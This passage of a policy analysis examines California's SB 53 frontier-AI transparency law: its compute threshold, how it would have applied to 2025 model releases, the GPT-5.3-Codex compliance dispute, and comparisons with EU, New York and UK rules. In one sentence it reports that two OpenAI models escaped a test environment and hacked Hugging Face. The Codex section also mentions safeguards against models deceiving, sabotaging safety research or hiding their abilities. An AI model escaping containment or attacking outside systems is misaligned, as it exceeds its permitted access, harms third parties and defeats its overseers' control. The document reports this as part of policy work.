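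A company can include the summaries in its usual model card or system card. Meta's card for Llama 4 would not have been enough, because it described Meta's tests without giving results. The law does not require any particular test or amount of detail. Companies have to give the model's release date but not the dates of their tests, so a company could comply and still leave people wondering whether it had finished testing before release, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

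SB 53 meets most of the demands the British parliamentarians made of Google in August 2025. It counts any model the public can use as deployed, and it specifies when the report is due. The law is weaker on their third demand, that Google disclose who tests each model and when. A company could probably comply by writing that outside evaluators had tested the model for cyber risks, without naming them or saying whether any were part of a government.

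Companies may redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules are stricter than the exceptions in the Seoul commitments, which let a company withhold information without disclosing that it had done so.

The law also partly addresses Zach Stein-Perlman's objection that most of the danger comes from models a company uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot check them.

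A large developer that fails to publish a proper report, breaks its own framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about that framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's Attorney General can sue under this law, so a campaign group such as PauseAI could complain about a late report but couldn't use the law to take the company to court. A million dollars is very little to Google, so the prospect of a public lawsuit is probably the greater deterrent.

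### How SB 53 would have applied to the 2025 releases

SB 53 was not yet law when the three disputed models came out. Whether it would have covered any of them is uncertain, because Google, OpenAI and xAI did not publish the total amount of computing they used to train the models.

If Gemini 2.5 Pro was above the threshold, Google's report would have been due on 25 March 2025. The first model card would have been late and inadequate, and Google could not have complied before 28 April, when it published its dangerous-capability results.

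Google's best defence would have been SB 53's exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Tulsee Doshi had said that experimental releases were for collecting feedback and making improvements. But Google opened the model to everyone within four days, and it would be hard to persuade a court that all those people were mainly helping with development. UK AISI's late access would not have been a violation in itself, because the law does not require companies to give outsiders early access.

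OpenAI's argument that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model would have been irrelevant, because the statutory definition does not mention intelligence. Whether a model needs a report depends on how much computing its developer used to train it, regardless of how capable the model is. GPT-4.1 was much cheaper to use than GPT-4.5, which suggests that it was smaller and took less computing to train, but this is weak evidence because companies can set prices for other reasons.

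xAI would have had the most trouble if Grok 4 was above the threshold. It published no report for 42 days, and its only safety framework was a draft that did not apply to the model. Not having a framework for a frontier model would have been a separate violation. xAI might have argued that its own revenue was too low for it to count as a large developer. But the law includes the revenue of affiliates, and Elon Musk also controlled X, whose revenue was well above $500 million.

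SB 53 would have settled the arguments about experimental labels and deadlines fairly easily, but replaced them with a question about computing that only the companies could answer.

### Computing power as a definition of "frontier"

Lawmakers had a good reason to choose a number: before training starts, a company can estimate whether a model will pass 10²⁶ operations, but it can't know whether the finished model will match its competitors'. A fixed number also makes it harder to argue, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that a model isn't a frontier model.

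The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or other material modification by the developer. For example, if a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply, even though neither stage alone would reach the threshold. A company could therefore cross the threshold by updating an existing model. The statute does not mention distillation, so it is less clear whether the computing used for a large model counts towards a smaller one trained on its output.

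The weakness is that computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning and other later training. They therefore seem to cover the same main stages as the statutory total.

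Anthropic did not list the models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on LessWrong, guessed that the smaller ones probably included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and that Mythos and Fable used more compute. If he is roughly right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's most powerful models but not several that many people would call frontier models.

SB 53 leaves out some models that the earlier Seoul commitments cover. Under the Seoul definition, a model that matches the best in the world is a frontier model however its developer trained it. But if training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 does not require the developer to publish a safety report when the model is released. For such a model, Californians still depend on the voluntary commitments and the company's own policy.

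Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged the problem the same day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported his view that much recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that a rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations could miss capable models. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it had recommended one a tenth as high, 10²⁵, for large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because he thought Anthropic trained its models more efficiently.

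That makes the proposal more credible, though Anthropic also benefits from telling people how efficient it is. Lowering the threshold would be a simple but temporary improvement. If developers needed only a third as much computing each year to reach the same capability, the tenfold reduction would be offset in about two years. McCandlish argued that regulators should also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. A capability test would last longer, but it would bring back the disputes over measurement that a computing threshold avoids.

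The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of the opposite risk, that a broad definition would impose unnecessary rules on relatively harmless models. California's revenue limit reduces this risk, since small companies would have to provide only the basic report.

Lawmakers expected the definition to become outdated, so SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review it every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists the terms under review, including "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider whether a company can tell early on that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The current definition does fairly well on the first criterion but badly on the second. The department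 can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would still require legislation.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about whether a company had followed its own safety framework. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026 and published a safety report with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the company's first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity.

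The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul signatories' frameworks, soon accused OpenAI of breaking the law. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the group argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for a model at that level, meant to stop it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

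OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

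The Midas Project rejected both parts of this answer. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

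The text of SB 53 makes OpenAI's reply look somewhat weaker. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. A clarification in a safety report probably doesn't meet this requirement if it changed the rule. If it only explained the rule, it would have to fit the words OpenAI had already published. The statute excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not failures to follow a framework. A sincere misreading might therefore reduce the penalty without excusing the violation.

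But ambiguous wording can also make a violation hard to prove, and OpenAI could point to completed testing and a consistent interpretation of the wording. The public evidence supports a serious complaint but does not establish that OpenAI broke the law. By 10 February, the Attorney General's office had told Nolan that it could not comment, even to confirm or deny an investigation.

Nolan reported that penalties could run into millions of dollars, which would take several violations because the penalty for each is capped at $1 million. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. Companies write their own safety plans, can change them when necessary, and mainly have to be honest about whether they follow them.

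This dispute was possible because OpenAI published its report on time. Critics could compare OpenAI's High rating with its framework within days of the release, which Google's critics could not do for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But making frameworks binding also gives companies a reason to write vague ones, which are harder to violate.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how the law is supposed to work. Companies are trusted to design their own risk management and publish the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. According to the report, one of the choices California still has to make is how detailed the frameworks should be. The detail matters because an official can't easily check whether a company followed a rule that even the company finds ambiguous, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

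### Proposals to strengthen SB 53

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to make the law stricter. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* that the company wanted AI companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. A month earlier, two of OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI company, said such rules could protect OpenAI by raising smaller competitors' costs, but he also thought the rules might be necessary.

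California's governor, Gavin Newsom, went further in November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline safety standards set by the state rather than by companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would fill the largest gap in the current reporting duty, which allows a company to use no outside evaluators as long as it discloses this.

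These recommendations are not yet law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold Anthropic now recommends for California. The EU relies less on a single number than California does, because a company can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold does.

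Developers of these models have to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties apply when a company first supplies a model on the EU market in the course of business, whether or not it charges. An "experimental" label would not by itself exempt a model that a company offered to ordinary users.

A Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 sets out the details of reporting. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

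Under that chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a detailed "Model Report" on each model by the time it puts the model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and describes its tests and safeguards. The company can take up to 15 more business days if it submits an interim report and the office believes it is acting in good faith. This resembles publishing a summary on release day and the full report later, except that both documents go to the regulator.

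The public is entitled to much less. Signatories promise to publish a summarised version of the report "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information, and the code sets no separate deadline for publishing the summary. The public could therefore wait weeks for any results, as it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, even if the company had satisfied the AI Office on the day of release.

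The EU's approach is better suited to information that would be dangerous to publish, and a regulator can ask follow-up questions that a reader can't. The EU code is also stricter than California's SB 53 about outside evaluation. It generally requires independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. But SB 53 is more useful to someone deciding whether to use a model, because the results have to be public by the time the model is released.

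The table compares the EU rules with the Seoul commitments and SB 53.

| Question | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Over 10²⁶ operations | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can add others |
| What is a release? | Not defined | Access for third parties, except mainly for development or evaluation | First supply on the EU market, free or paid |
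| Which updates need a new report? | Not stated | Substantial modifications, by criteria the company publishes | Those that materially undermine the case for accepting the risks |
| When is the report due? | No date | By release | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
| Who gets it? | The public, with exceptions | The public, with justified redactions | The regulator; a summary for the public where necessary |

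(The EU rule on updates is much like the condition that Google added to its own framework in April 2026.)

The EU duties began on 2 August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company of Google's size, the maximum fine is thousands of times the Californian penalty for one violation.

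### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, the act requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks. They must report incidents within 72 hours, while SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

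For safety reports at release, the act mostly reinforces California's approach. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and considers this the right starting point for a technology that changes too quickly for detailed rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed and that modest ones mirroring what companies already did became law. That helps explain why SB 53 lets companies choose their own tests and thresholds.

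### The UK's position

The UK helped organise the Seoul commitments but has not made them binding. Labour promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. By July 2026 the government was considering a legal requirement for testing before deployment, according to eWeek. As of December 2026, Britain has no law requiring a safety report when a company releases a frontier model.

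British users benefit from California's SB 53 because companies must publish the reports it requires on their websites, where anyone can read them. But no British authority can act if a report is late or misleading, and the EU's Model Reports go to an office in which the UK has no role. If Google released another flagship model without a report, a British minister could still do little more than remind the company of its promises.

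A British law could also require every report to state whether UK AISI tested the model, and whether it did so before or after release. SB 53 leaves this question partly open.
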